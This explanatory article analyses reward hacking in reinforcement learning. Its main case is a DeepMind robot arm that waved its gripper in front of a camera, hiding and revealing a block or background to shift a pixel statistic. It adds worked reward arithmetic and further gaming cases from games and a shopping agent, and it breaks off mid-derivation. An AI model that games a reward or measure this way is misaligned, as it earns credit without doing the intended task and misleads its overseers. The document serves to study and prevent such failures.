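# Gaming a reward computed from camera pixels: hiding and revealing objects to move an image statistic

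## How is a reward computed from camera pixels?

A robot can learn by trial and error from a reward, a number that scores its behaviour after each action. A learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to increase the reward. Some designers compute this number from the robot's camera images. For example, to train a robot to push a green block to the right, a designer might write a short program that finds the green pixels in each image, computes their average position, and gives a reward whenever the average shifts to the right. But the average can also shift to the right when the robot's arm covers part of the block, and the program cannot distinguish the two cases.

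A perceptual reward is computed from what a sensor shows rather than from the true state of the world. A number calculated from a camera image is a pixel statistic. Occlusion, where one thing blocks the camera's view of another, can change this statistic just as real movement does. *Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration* (Hertweck, Riedmiller and colleagues, 2020), from the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes a full recipe for such a reward and reports conditions under which a robot arm learned to exploit it by hiding coloured pixels.

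### Agents, returns and practice tasks

The methods behind all this go by the name of reinforcement learning, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey, lays out the usual vocabulary. An agent (here, the program that controls the robot) acts in an environment (the arm, the table, the block). At each step it receives an observation and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into the next action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and the return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with a discount factor γ, usually a number just below 1, shrinking the later ones:

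return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86. After 17 steps it counts for 0.84, so a policy that earns the reward sooner scores higher. Hertweck and colleagues used 0.99 and sent their robot 20 commands a second. By the survey's rule of thumb, a discount factor of 1 − 1/T gives a horizon of about T steps, which here means 100 steps, or five seconds.

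The simplest reward to write down is often a sparse one, which is 1 when the robot has done the task and 0 at every other moment. For lifting a block, Hertweck and colleagues gave a reward of 1 only while the grasp sensor was active and the gripper was more than 15 cm up. Such a reward leaves little ambiguity about the task, but it is very hard to learn from because an untrained arm moving at random will almost never pick up a block, and so will almost never receive a reward.

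Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning by Playing*, dealt with this by adding practice tasks, known as auxiliary tasks, each with its own reward and policy. A scheduler switches between the policies within a single attempt, and every policy learns from the experience that all of them collect. A policy that has learned to move the block tends to leave the hand close to it, where a successful lift is much more likely. The practice task rewards moving the block only because doing so produces useful experience.

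Practice rewards can still lead to specification gaming, which is behaviour that scores well on the reward as written without doing what the designer wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a simulated arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which put that face on top, and collected the reward without stacking anything. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the fault to the specification, not the learning algorithm, which worked correctly. They also count auxiliary rewards as part of the specification, so their definition covers an arm that games a practice task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly defines it as an action that developers or users did not intend and that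 scores highly on the evaluation function.

### Why roboticists turn to pixels

An obvious way to reward moving a block is to measure the block's position. Several of the 2018 practice rewards worked this way. One was given for an object's speed once it exceeded 3 mm per second, and another when two objects were within 10 cm of each other. This is easy in a simulator, which stores every object's position. On a real robot, the position has to be estimated from sensor data. According to Hertweck and colleagues, this requires camera calibration (establishing how pixels correspond to points in space), object detection (finding the block in the image) and pose estimation (working out its position and orientation). Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, add that 3D positions require specialised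 depth cameras, and that the estimates are less accurate when the object is distant, shiny or transparent, or when the lighting changes.

Simple sensor intentions (SSIs), proposed in 2020, avoid the measurement. They are practice tasks that reward a robot for deliberately changing a sensor reading, whatever the reading may mean. The hope is that a robot that can raise and lower its sensor readings at will must have learned to do something to the world. A touch sensor or a joint angle already gives a single number, so it needs no preparation. But each camera image in the block-lifting experiments had 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers. A separate practice task for each number would have required too many policies to manage, so Hertweck and colleagues reduced each image to a couple of numbers.

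### From image to number

The first step is to make a colour mask. The designer picks a colour range, such as a band of greens, and the program turns every pixel inside the range white and every other pixel black. Hertweck and colleagues chose their ranges by hand from rough estimates of the objects' colours. They also tried adding up the rewards from many colour ranges, so that the designer wouldn't need to know the block's colour beforehand.

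The second step is to take the mean position of the white pixels along each axis of the image. For the horizontal axis:

z = (sum of the column numbers of all matching pixels) / (number of matching pixels)

Suppose an image has 64 columns, numbered 0 to 63, and an upright green block fills columns 20 to 29. Each of these columns holds the same number of green pixels, so z is the average of the numbers from 20 to 29, which is 24.5. If the robot pushes the block one column to the right, z becomes 25.5. The vertical statistic uses row numbers in the same way.

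The number z contains no information about how many green pixels there are, whether they belong to one object or two, or why a pixel stopped being green.

### From number to reward

Hertweck and colleagues turn z into a reward in two ways. Both divide by the range of z (its largest possible value minus its smallest), which is 63 in the example.

The target reward grows as z approaches a chosen value:

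reward = 1 − |z − target| / range

They set the target at either the top of the range (63) or the bottom (0), and named these tasks "maximize" and "minimize". With the block at 24.5, the reward is 1 − 38.5/63, or about 0.39, for "maximize" and about 0.61 for "minimize". These rewards come at every step, even when nothing moves.

The signed change reward looks only at the difference between one step and the next:

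reward = α × (z now − z before) / range

Here α is +1 for the "increase" task and −1 for "decrease". A push from 24.5 to 25.5 gives a reward of 1/63, about 0.016, under "increase" and −1/63 under "decrease". A motionless block gives no reward under either. Because one scheme rewards a movement once and the other rewards a good position repeatedly, their raw totals differ greatly, so Hertweck and colleagues multiplied the change rewards by a constant to make the scales comparable.

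Hertweck and colleagues included the negative half of the signed change reward to rule out cyclic behaviour, in which an agent goes back and forth and is rewarded for each forward move. Without that half, the reward is positive-only, and when the arm was given a positive-only reward, it soon began hiding and revealing the block.

Both schemes need a value of z at every step, but an image with no green has no mean green position. In the 2020 recipe, the reward is zero at the first step, and after that the program uses the last known value whenever no pixel matches. (The wording would also allow the reward itself to freeze, but the stated purpose is to keep a sensor value available, so freezing z is the natural reading.) If the arm hides the block entirely, z stays at 24.5, so "increase" gives no reward while "maximize" still gives 0.39 per step. If the block then reappears on columns 30 to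 39, z jumps to 34.5 and "increase" rewards the whole ten-column change in one step.

The rule applies only when the colour disappears completely. If even one column of the block is still visible, such as column 29, the program computes a mean of 29, as if that column were the whole object.

In one task from *CRoSS* (2026), a suite of simulated robot tasks, losing sight of the measured object counts as a failure, whereas it is neutral under the last-known-value rule. The robot follows a line on the floor, and its camera image is 100 pixels wide. The reward is highest when the line's left edge is in the middle column and falls linearly towards the borders. If the edge disappears from view, the attempt ends with a reward of −1.

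### A discrepancy in the printed formula

The formula printed in the 2020 paper does not compute a mean. It adds up the column numbers of all columns that contain at least one matching pixel, then divides by the width of the image instead of the number of matching columns. It also counts each column once, however many green pixels it holds, though this makes no difference for an upright rectangular block. For the example block, the formula gives 245/64, or about 3.8, which is far from the block.

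The difference matters most when the arm gets in the way:

| Visible part of the block | True mean | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| All of it (columns 20 to 29) | 245/10 = 24.5 | 245/64 ≈ 3.83 |
| Right half (arm covers 20 to 24) | 135/5 = 27 | 135/64 ≈ 2.11 |
| Left half (arm covers 25 to 29) | 110/5 = 22 | 110/64 ≈ 1.72 |

Covering the left half of the block raises the true mean by 2.5 columns, as though the block had slid to the right, but it lowers the printed statistic. The true mean moves away from whatever the arm hides, so the direction of the change depends on which side is covered. The printed statistic falls when the arm covers any column except number 0, regardless of side, and rises again when the column is uncovered.

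The printed formula is most likely a mistake. In the text around it, Hertweck and colleagues describe calculating the mean location of the mask along each axis, and the caption of their illustration also refers to the distribution's mean. A shorter workshop version of *Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration* has the same description in words, without a formula. *Representation Matters*, a 2020 follow-up by Wulfmeier, Byravan and colleagues from an overlapping DeepMind team, reused the colour method and computed "the mean and variance (in pixel space)" of the masks. This doesn't prove what the original code did, but the main point hardly depends on it. An arm can shift either statistic without touching the block, and only the direction of the shift is in doubt. All later arithmetic uses the true mean.

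### Other rewards that depend on what a camera shows

Averaging colours is one of several ways to compute a reward from camera images. A designer can also reward the robot for making its camera image resemble a picture of the finished task, usually after a neural network has compressed both images into short lists of numbers. A person can watch the robot and judge the result, and a reward model can learn to imitate those judgements. Or the designer can use a visual reward model, a trained network that uses images or video of a robot to score how well it did the task. *RoboReward* (2026) introduced two of these, and the larger one had the best overall accuracy of the 22 models in its comparison.

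Hand-written pixel rewards have not gone away, however. Shahriar and colleagues reward a robot for how large the target object looks. A colour filter or an object detector produces a mask of the target at every step, and the program computes the share s of the image's pixels that the mask covers. An S-shaped curve then stretches the low end of the scale, so that a distant object still gives a usable signal:

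reward = 2 / (1 + e^(−10s)) − 1

A mask that fills 1% of the image gives a reward of about 0.05, one that fills 10% gives 0.46, and one that fills 50% gives 0.99. The method assumes a camera mounted on the robot, because only then does the object reliably grow in the image as the robot gets closer. In simulated reaching tasks, this reward did about as well as one based on the true distance, and training was more stable. For picking objects up, Shahriar and colleagues gave the mask reward only when the mask lay in the part of the image between the gripper's fingers. Nine of eleven training runs then passed 90% success, compared with two of eleven for a system that had the object's true 3D position. The position-based system also had no such guidance about where to grip, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a mask instead of the true position.

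On a real arm, the outcome depended on the quality of the mask. The arm learned to reach for objects within 60,000 steps when it used a detector called Detic. Another detector, Grounding DINO, often marked objects that were not there. Shahriar and colleagues report that the agent tried to exploit the reward from these false masks and failed to reach the real targets.

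## What did DeepMind's robot arm do to its pixel reward?

Hertweck and colleagues wanted a robot arm to learn to lift a coloured block using only camera images and its own sensors. The arm practised moving the block's average position in the image, and with this practice it learned to lift the block. The researchers then varied the set-up to find out what the method depended on. In two of the variations, the arm changed the average position by blocking the camera's view.

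### The arm and its task

The robot was a seven-jointed Sawyer arm with a two-fingered gripper. It faced a 20 cm by 20 cm basket holding a 3D-printed cube with 5 cm sides. Three cameras pointed towards the middle of the basket, two from its front corners and one from the back left. The gripper worked between the cameras and the cube, so reaching for the cube sometimes blocked a camera's view.

Twenty times a second, the agent chose how fast to move the hand in each of three directions, how fast to turn the wrist, and how fast to open or close the fingers. The hand could move at up to 7 cm per second in any one direction, so it needed about three seconds to cross the basket. The agent received the three images and readings such as the joint angles, the forces at the wrist and the state of the grasp sensor, but no direct reading of the block's position.

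The real task was lifting. Its reward used only the grasp sensor and the gripper's height, which the program calculated from the joint angles, so it didn't depend on a camera.

### Switching between practice and lifting

Each attempt, or episode, had three parts. At the start of each part, the scheduler picked a policy, and a practice policy then ran for 200 steps, or ten seconds. In one episode, the arm might spend ten seconds trying to move the green pixels to the right, then ten seconds trying to move them up the image, and then ten seconds trying to lift.

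All the policies learned from one shared store of recorded steps. The program could work out the reward for each step under every task, so if the arm knocked the block to the right while trying to move it to the left, the policy for moving right learned from the accident. Riedmiller and colleagues also trained each policy to start from wherever the previous one had stopped.

The simplest scheduler picks policies at random, and Hertweck and colleagues used it for nearly all their simulated experiments. On the real robot, where experience was scarce, they used a scheduler that learns. In the version that Riedmiller and colleagues describe, it keeps a table of how much main-task reward followed each choice, averaged over the last 50 episodes. It then picks a task with a probability proportional to

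exp(average main-task reward after this choice / η)

When η is small, the scheduler almost always picks the best choice so far, and its picks become nearly random as η grows. Until the arm has lifted something, every average is zero, so the scheduler is equally likely to pick any practice task.

### What the arm learned

In the basic simulated experiment, the arm's four practice tasks were to increase and to decrease the average position of the block's colour along each of the image's two axes. Sixty-four simulated arms collected experience at once. After about 500 episodes per arm, the agent began to earn some reward for moving the average, and the arm began to touch the block lightly. Contact became stronger after about 1,000 episodes, and after about 2,000 the arm was lifting the block deliberately. Its performance levelled off at around 4,000. When Hertweck and colleagues gave the agent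 only the lifting reward, it never learned to lift.

The "minimize" and "maximize" rewards worked about as well as the change rewards. A hand-designed reward that guided the gripper to the block and then rewarded a grasp led to faster learning, but using it on a real robot would have required measuring the block's position.

One of the four practice tasks, lowering the block's average height, contributed little because the block usually lay near the bottom of the basket already, so the arm could earn little more reward. Hertweck and colleagues describe this task as possibly not very useful. The arm still learned to lift, so a single poor practice task evidently does not ruin the method.

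They also applied pixel rewards to other tasks and to a real arm:

| Main task | Robot | Practice rewards | Experience needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | Simulated | Change in colour position (4 tasks) | About 4,000 episodes on each of 64 arms |
| Stack two blocks | Simulated | "Minimize" and "maximize" colour position | About 20,000 episodes on each of 64 arms |
| Lift a block | Real | Change in colour position (4 tasks), touch on and off (2 tasks) | About 9,000 episodes, or six days |
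| Catch a ball in a cup | Real | Change in colour position (4 tasks) | About 4,000 episodes, or three days |

The simulated lifting experiment used far more experience than the real one. If every episode lasted its full 30 seconds, 4,000 episodes on each of 64 arms would total about 89 days of movement. Hertweck and colleagues accepted the waste because they wanted the quick answers they could get by running the arms in parallel.

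The real arm first pushed the block around. It then learned to move the block to the sides of the basket, where it got its first touch rewards, and soon afterwards to grasp and lift it. Riedmiller and colleagues had taught a real arm to lift in about 1,200 episodes, or ten hours, with practice rewards for opening the fingers, closing them and being near the block. They used a different arm with simpler controls, so the pixel rewards may not account for the whole difference in learning time.

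The real-robot reward also used two cameras, which viewed the basket from perpendicular directions. The program computed the practice reward for each camera and added the results. Before any rescaling, a push that moves the average by one column earns 2/63 if the change appears in both images and 1/63 if it appears in only one. The arm could therefore get the full reward only by moving the average the right way in both views, but by covering part of the block in one view it could still earn that camera's part of the reward. Hertweck and colleagues introduced the sum to make the signal more robust, and they do not mention hiding as a reason.

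In another experiment on the real robot, DeepMind added up the rewards from several colour ranges and swapped the block for objects of other colours and shapes during training. Success fell after a swap and then recovered. The arm eventually lifted a wide variety of objects, and a picture in the paper shows it holding a soft, multicoloured baby toy.

In the ball-in-a-cup task, the robot had to swing a ball on a 40 cm string and catch it in a cup attached to its wrist. The designers gave the cup a woven net so the cameras could see the ball inside it, and they chose joint limits partly to keep the ball and cup visible to both cameras at all times. They used a separate motion-tracking system to determine whether the robot had caught the ball. These choices gave the robot fewer opportunities to hide the ball, although Hertweck and colleagues do not connect them with the hiding they saw elsewhere.

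### Hiding and revealing the block

Hertweck and colleagues computed the practice rewards from three camera angles, and the arm learned to lift with each, though at different speeds. It also learned to lift with 22 practice tasks that covered the touch sensor and joint angles as well as the camera images.

Hertweck and colleagues removed the penalty for moving the average the wrong way, which left a positive-only reward. They report that the agent quickly learned to exploit this, for example by "moving the gripper back and forth in front of camera". The gripper alternately hid and revealed the block, and the agent collected a reward each time the average shifted the right way, even if the block stayed still.

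They conclude that a penalty for the opposite change is "mandatory", which is a strong word for a finding that takes up one sentence of their paper. They show no learning curve for the positive-only reward and do not say how many training runs they did or how many ended in hiding. It is also unclear whether any of these arms learned to lift despite the exploit. Their use of "for example" means there may have been other exploits that they did not describe.

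### Hiding the background

The second failure came from a test of whether the chosen colour had to belong to a single object. Hertweck and colleagues first put two blocks of the same colour in the basket. The program then averages over both, so if they look equally large, pushing one block by one column moves the average by only half a column. The arm still learned to lift, and it also succeeded when an immovable part of the basket had the same colour as the block.

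They then made more of the background match the block. "At some point", they report, the agent failed to learn to handle the block and instead tried to change the average by "hiding pixels with the arm and gripper". Here the arm was covering the background, so the agent didn't need to move the block.

This happened with what Hertweck and colleagues call their standard pixel rewards. Elsewhere they use the word "standard" for the "increase" and "decrease" rewards, which already include the penalty, so the penalty evidently did not prevent this kind of hiding. (An arm can cover some pixels and leave them covered, in which case the average never moves back.)

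Hertweck and colleagues do not give a percentage for how much matching background is too much, and as with the first failure, they give no curves, success rates or number of runs. They say the background could be filtered out of the image but leave this for future work. Both failures appear in a list of tests that builds on the simulated lifting experiment, and the one comparison with the real robot in that list is labelled as such. The arm that hid pixels was therefore probably simulated, although they do not say so outright.

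Shorter accounts of the project leave out the failures. In the workshop version, Hertweck and colleagues write that lifting still works if "(small) parts of the background" share the object's colour, but they don't describe what happens when the parts are large. On DeepMind's web page for the project, they explain that rewarding changes in colour statistics leads to varied exploration and to behaviour such as grasping, but they mention neither failure. The evidence for both kinds of hiding is therefore a few sentences in the full paper. Because the people who wrote them built the system and watched it, those sentences are good evidence that the arm hid pixels, but they are little evidence of how often a similar arm would do so.

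### What the hiding cost

The arm could not earn the lifting reward by hiding pixels, because waving the gripper in front of a camera does not activate the grasp sensor. If the colour average had been the final goal, an arm that hid pixels would have counted as a success.

The agent lost useful experience. An arm that keeps pushing a block around will eventually grasp it by accident and earn its first lifting reward, but the arm doesn't need to touch the block if it can move the average by other means. The shared store of experience then fills with recordings of the arm hiding the block, from which the lifting policy can learn very little. This leaves the agent in much the same position as one trained without practice rewards, which never learned to lift.

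A matching background, here a largely green one, is especially damaging because the arm can earn reward in any of the four colour-based practice tasks by hiding pixels. In the basic experiment, only the "decrease" task was unhelpful, and the other three still gave the arm a reason to push the block.

A learned scheduler would not necessarily help, because it avoids unproductive practice by checking which choices led to a lift, and it cannot do this before the first lift. Wulfmeier and colleagues later changed the scheduler so that, during this early phase, it favours practice tasks whose average reward has been rising. An arm that is getting better at hiding would also produce a rising reward. Their rule does not distinguish this from useful progress, so it could give the arm more time to hide, though they do not report such a case.

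Practice tasks that use other sensors may offer some protection. Two of the six tasks on the real robot used the touch sensor, which the arm could not activate by covering pixels. Hertweck and colleagues did not test whether these tasks would have been enough for the robot to learn despite a matching background.

### Later work by the same group

Four later papers by overlapping teams at DeepMind use related methods, but none of them discusses the hiding problem again. The closest in method is by Wulfmeier and colleagues, who reused the colour averages. They gave a simulated arm only the "minimize" and "maximize" rewards, and compared the colour averages with features that neural networks had learned from images, such as the positions of objects or of key points on them. With four practice tasks, the colour averages and these learned features all helped the agent to learn. A compressed image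 code that mixed several properties of the scene in each number did not work well. They judged the features by how well the agent did on the final task, and do not discuss whether the agent ever changed a feature's value by blocking the camera's view.

In *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2023), Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues went back to measuring where objects were. Their ten robots practised simpler tasks as steps towards stacking a red object on a blue one, and the reward for lifting grew with the red object's height. The robots had to rely on camera images and their own body sensors, while a separate tracking system supplied the object positions for the reward. The final policy stacked successfully in 96% of attempts.

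*Less is more* (Riedmiller, Gesmundo and colleagues, 2023) also used colour masks, but to simplify what a robot sees. One part of the system marks the target object in the image and passes the mask, usually with an outline of the scene, to a second part that controls the arm. In one version, the first part sends only a small dot at the centre of the mask, which is close to the statistic that Hertweck and colleagues had rewarded. In a later test, a system that filtered the image with a language-guided detector was trained to lift an apple in front of an office scene. It then succeeded in every test against a plain blue background, compared with 3.27% for an ordinary image-based system. But the filtering applied to the policy's input, while the reward came from reaching the object and lifting it above a set height, so the experiment did not show whether a filtered pixel reward would stop an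 arm from hiding things.

In *Real-World Fluid Directed Rigid Body Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bhardwaj, Romano and colleagues (2024) built a shallow box in which nine air jets blow table tennis balls around. The agent's reward was proportional to an orange ball's height in the image, measured in pixels. It learned to keep the ball near the top in about a million steps. The agent controlled only the air valves and had no arm to put in front of the camera.

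*MONA* (2025), from another DeepMind team, studies an agent that blocks a camera, but only in a toy grid world. The agent can push a block into the camera's line of sight and so collect a reward several times.

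## Why does rewarding only favourable changes pay for hiding and revealing?

The arm that waved its gripper in front of the camera was learning from a reward that differed from the signed change reward in one respect. For the "increase" task, a positive-only reward is:

reward = max(0, z now − z before) / range

The function max(0, …) keeps a positive change and replaces a negative one with zero. The agent still earns 1/63 when the average shifts one column to the right, but loses nothing when it shifts back.

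If the average moves around and returns to where it started, it has moved the same total distance right as left. Under the signed change reward, these movements cancel and the agent's total reward is zero. Under the positive-only reward, the agent keeps the reward for moving the average right and can repeat the round trip, so ten trips earn ten times as much as one. This works with any change the arm can undo, whether the arm moved the block or only covered it.

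Hertweck and colleagues relied on a ceiling when they chose the scale of their signed rewards. A block that starts at a random position has, on average, half the range left to travel, so even a perfect policy for "increase" earns half the range on average and then has nothing more to gain. A positive-only reward has no such ceiling, and the total depends only on how long the arm keeps going. (Discounting makes the sum finite, but each round trip still adds something.)

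### One sweep in numbers

The numbers below are made up for illustration, not measured from DeepMind's robot. The block fills columns 20 to 29 and stays still. The gripper looks exactly as wide as the block, hides every row it crosses, and moves from left to right.

| Columns behind the gripper | Visible part of the block | Average z | Change in z | Change that earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
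| 10 to 19 | 20 to 29 | 24.5 | – | – |
| 15 to 24 | 25 to 29 | 27 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| 19 to 28 | 29 | 29 | +2 | 2 |
| 20 to 29 | None | 29 (last known value) | 0 | 0 |
| 21 to 30 | 20 | 20 | −9 | 0 |
| 25 to 34 | 20 to 24 | 22 | +2 | 2 |
| 30 to 39 | 20 to 29 | 24.5 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| Whole sweep | | | 0 | 9 |

The average rises as the gripper covers the block from the left, falls by nine columns when the block's left edge reappears, and rises again as the rest comes into view. The agent earns 9/63, or about 0.14, even though the block has not moved.

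The return sweep also earns nine columns, but in a single jump. The gripper comes from the right and covers the block's right side first, so the average falls from 24.5 to 20. It stays at 20 while the block is hidden, then jumps to 29 when column 29 reappears. The jump depends on the program using the last known value when no green is visible. If the program gave no reward for the first image after a disappearance, the return sweep would earn nothing, but the outward sweep would still earn nine columns. A gripper half as wide as the block never hides it completely, so this rule never applies, and a sweep in either direction earns five columns.

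The 5 cm block fills ten columns, so each column covers 0.5 cm. A full sweep covers 20 columns, or 10 cm. At the robot's top speed of 7 cm per second, with 20 commands a second, the gripper moves 0.35 cm per step and needs about 29 steps for a sweep. A practice policy runs for 200 steps, which is enough for seven sweeps and a total reward of 7 × 9/63 = 1.

For comparison, pushing the block all the way to the right edge of the image would raise the average from 24.5 to 58.5 and earn 34/63, or 0.54. (The basket's wall would stop the block a little sooner.) After that, the agent can earn nothing more by pushing right.

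Discounting changes this comparison. The agent earns all the reward for a single push in the first 49 steps, while the reward for sweeping is spread over 200. With Hertweck and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, both discounted rewards come to about 0.43. If the agent had only these two options, it would have no strong reason to prefer sweeping.

A much smaller movement earns far more than either. Once the gripper covers the block, it can move back and forth between one column to the left of that position and one column to the right. The only visible part of the block then alternates between column 29 and column 20, and the average jumps by nine columns each time column 29 reappears. Each cycle takes 2 cm of travel, or about six steps. Over 200 steps, including the time to reach the block, this earns about 4.5 before discounting and 1.8 after. A real arm would earn somewhat less because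 it cannot reverse instantly. Hertweck and colleagues report that the gripper moved back and forth but do not say how far.

The agent can also earn reward without limit by moving the block itself back and forth. If an arm held the block and did this for 200 steps, the block's rightward movements would add up to 35 cm, earning 70/63, or 1.11. An arm that could only push would earn less because it would have to go around the block before each change of direction.

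### Why hiding is easier to learn than pushing

Carrying the block earns slightly more reward than sweeping past it, yet Hertweck and colleagues report that the arm quickly learned to hide and reveal the block. They do not say what it tried first, but the task's geometry gives good reason to expect the arm to discover hiding early.

The gripper can cover the block from anywhere on the line between the camera and the block, whereas touching the block requires matching its position in all three directions. Being close to the camera even helps with covering, since the gripper looks larger and crosses the image faster. DeepMind's cameras looked into the basket from its corners, so an untrained arm moving at random would often have crossed these lines. Contact with the block took much longer, with even light touches coming only after hundreds of episodes.

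Hiding the block is also easy to repeat. A push moves the block, perhaps against a wall where the gripper cannot get behind it, so the next push needs a different movement. When the gripper only passes in front of the block, the block stays where it was, so the same movement works again a second later.

The positive-only reward also favours random waving from the start. Under a signed reward, a gripper that crosses the view and leaves again earns zero overall, so the learning algorithm does not consistently reinforce random crossings. With the positive-only reward, every complete crossing in the example earns nine columns in either direction. The algorithm only has to learn that reward tends to follow movement in front of the camera, without having to find a particular direction or target.

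A positive-only version of the "decrease" task would reward leftward changes, and the sweep in the table also contains nine columns of those. The same movement therefore earns reward on two practice tasks that were meant to send the block in opposite directions. The vertical pair has the same weakness if the gripper moves up and down in front of the block. The four tasks were meant to produce varied experience, but they could end up producing only two kinds of gripper movement in front of the block.

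The arm can earn reward by hiding and revealing the block because the reward does not penalise losses and the average shifts when the block is partly covered, as it does when the block moves. If the designers had fixed only the average, for example by measuring the block's true position, the arm could still have collected endless reward, but only by moving the block back and forth. For a practice task this would have been fairly harmless, because the arm would still have been handling the block.

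### Ignoring losses: a bicycle that rode in circles

In a much older experiment, the reward measured position correctly but ignored losses. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a particular place. A reward only for arriving would have been very sparse, so in their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal. They "did not punish it for driving away from it", and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

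If the goal is far away, a bicycle circling with a radius of 20 metres gets about 40 metres closer during one half of each lap and loses that distance during the other half. A reward proportional to the distance gained, with no penalty for distance lost, would count those 40 metres on every lap, even though the bicycle never ended a lap nearer to the goal. The experiment involved no camera or hidden objects, but Hertweck and colleagues cite it to explain why their own reward penalises changes in the wrong direction.

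Later accounts sometimes change where the agent circled. Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that it circled its starting point, but *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes it as circling the goal at varying distances. The later version makes the failure look less severe, because it implies that the agent had at least learned to reach the goal, rather than learning little beyond balancing and turning.

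*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on a paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, gives a simple numerical version of the bicycle problem. The bicycle can move left or right along a row of four positions, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move to the right between positions. A move to the right then gives 2 and a move to the left gives −1, so moving right and then back left gives a total reward of 1.

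Riding straight from the leftmost position to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Each detour the agent makes first adds 1 to this total. Without discounting, the agent always does better by delaying its arrival, and Klassen concludes that the bicycle now does better by going in a circle than by going to the goal.

A discount factor would change the answer in this example. With a factor of 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51, while riding straight to the goal is worth about 103, because the 100 loses value the longer the agent postpones it. A bonus that ignores losses therefore does not always produce circling. The result depends on how large the final reward is, how soon the agent can reach it and how heavily the designer discounts future rewards.

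In DeepMind's setup, a separate policy received the reward for lifting, so the practice policies had no final reward to lose by repeatedly hiding and revealing objects. An arm practising "increase" could therefore wave in front of the camera for the full ten seconds.

In some environments, the change reverses without any action by the agent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by learning systems, includes a case from the video game StarCraft II. Researchers trained teams of agents to fight small battles and rewarded them for damaging enemy units, counting lost shield points as well as lost health. Units of one race, the Protoss, have shields that grow back over time. According to Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, the agents passed up chances to finish off these units, instead letting the shields recover and then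 damaging them again. This increased their reward because it counted damage correctly but subtracted nothing when the shields grew back.

The same problem can arise with language models that carry out tasks in several steps. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent that has to find a lotion with the right size, scent and price. The agent picks body wash by mistake and later goes back to the lotion. The paper's reward is signed, so the mistake takes away some of the credit the agent had earned. If the reward counted only progress, the agent could swap lotion for body wash and back again, and earn something each time it returned to the lotion. With the settings in the paper's example, an agent that had already met all four requirements would earn about 0.57 for each return, where the complete task is worth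 1.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* cites a 1998 textbook in which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warned against using the reward to tell an agent how to do a task, because an agent rewarded for subgoals may find a way to reach them without reaching the real goal. In the StarCraft case, damage was a reasonable sign that a team was winning until the agents learned to cause damage without winning.

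### Mistaking pixels for progress: an agent that watched flowers

The other fault is that the measurement does not distinguish the intended change from a change in appearance. This can cause trouble even when the agent cannot earn the same reward twice. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Peter Whidden, a programmer who trained an agent to play the 1996 video game Pokémon Red. To finish the game, a player has to travel through many towns and routes, and an agent acting at random takes a very long time to reach anything the game marks as progress. Whidden wanted to reward exploration, and he used the screen image as a sign of it.

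His program kept a store of shrunken screen images and, at every step, searched it for the closest matches to the current screen. If no stored image was within a set distance, the program rewarded the agent and added the new screen to the store. Otherwise, the agent received no reward.

At first the rule worked, and the agent left the room where the game begins and went outdoors. But then, in Whidden's account, it "became fixated on a particular area in the starting town". The area had animated water, flowers and walking characters. Their changing combinations kept producing screens that the program had not stored, and collecting these was easier than travelling to the next town.

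A cycle like the arm's would fail under this rule. An agent walking between two rooms would earn a reward for each new view only the first time, because the store only grows. To keep earning rewards, the agent needs a supply of new views, which several independently moving parts can provide. For instance, if three characters each wandered over ten squares of their own, they could produce 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 arrangements, not counting the states of the water and the flowers. The supply is finite, but it can outlast a training run.

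The robot arm had to move its gripper to create each change in its camera image, while the agent in Pokémon Red only had to stay where it could see scenery that changed by itself. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, after an imagined novelty-seeking agent that stops in front of a television showing random static.

Whidden raised the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from every stored screen to count as new. The ripples and petals no longer changed the screen enough, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. This worked because animation changed a small part of the screen, while a new place changed most of it. If the threshold is too high, though, two different places that look alike would count as one, and the agent would earn nothing for finding the second.

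He later stopped comparing screens. In October 2024 he released a second version of the training program in *Train RL agents to play Pokemon Red*, under his username, PWhiddy. This version rewards the agent for reaching new coordinates on the game's map. Flowers do not change the agent's coordinates, so the agent earns nothing by watching them. The new version trains faster and gets as far as the city of Cerulean, but it includes other changes, so the improvement may not be due to the coordinate reward alone.

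Dharna and colleagues attribute the failure to the combination of a reward for novelty, random animation in the game and an agent that works from raw pixels. An agent that registered only the presence of flowers, and not their exact shape and colour, would not have failed in this way. They add that such an agent might find another source of novelty in its simplified view of the game.

Whidden's rule would not fully protect a robot's camera reward either. It would stop rewarding an arm that repeated exactly the same wave, because every image in the wave would already be in the store. But the arm appears in the picture, so by varying its path it could keep producing images that the program had never stored, without touching the block.

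## What does a penalty for the opposite change fix, and what does it leave open?

The signed change reward subtracts decreases in the average, which a positive-only reward leaves out. As the gripper sweeps past a still block, the average rises by 4.5 columns, falls by 9 and rises by another 4.5. These changes add up to zero, so the agent gets no net reward for the sweep, compared with nine columns under the positive-only reward.

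### Why round trips cancel

The same thing happens on any round trip. Over n steps, the changes in z add up to:

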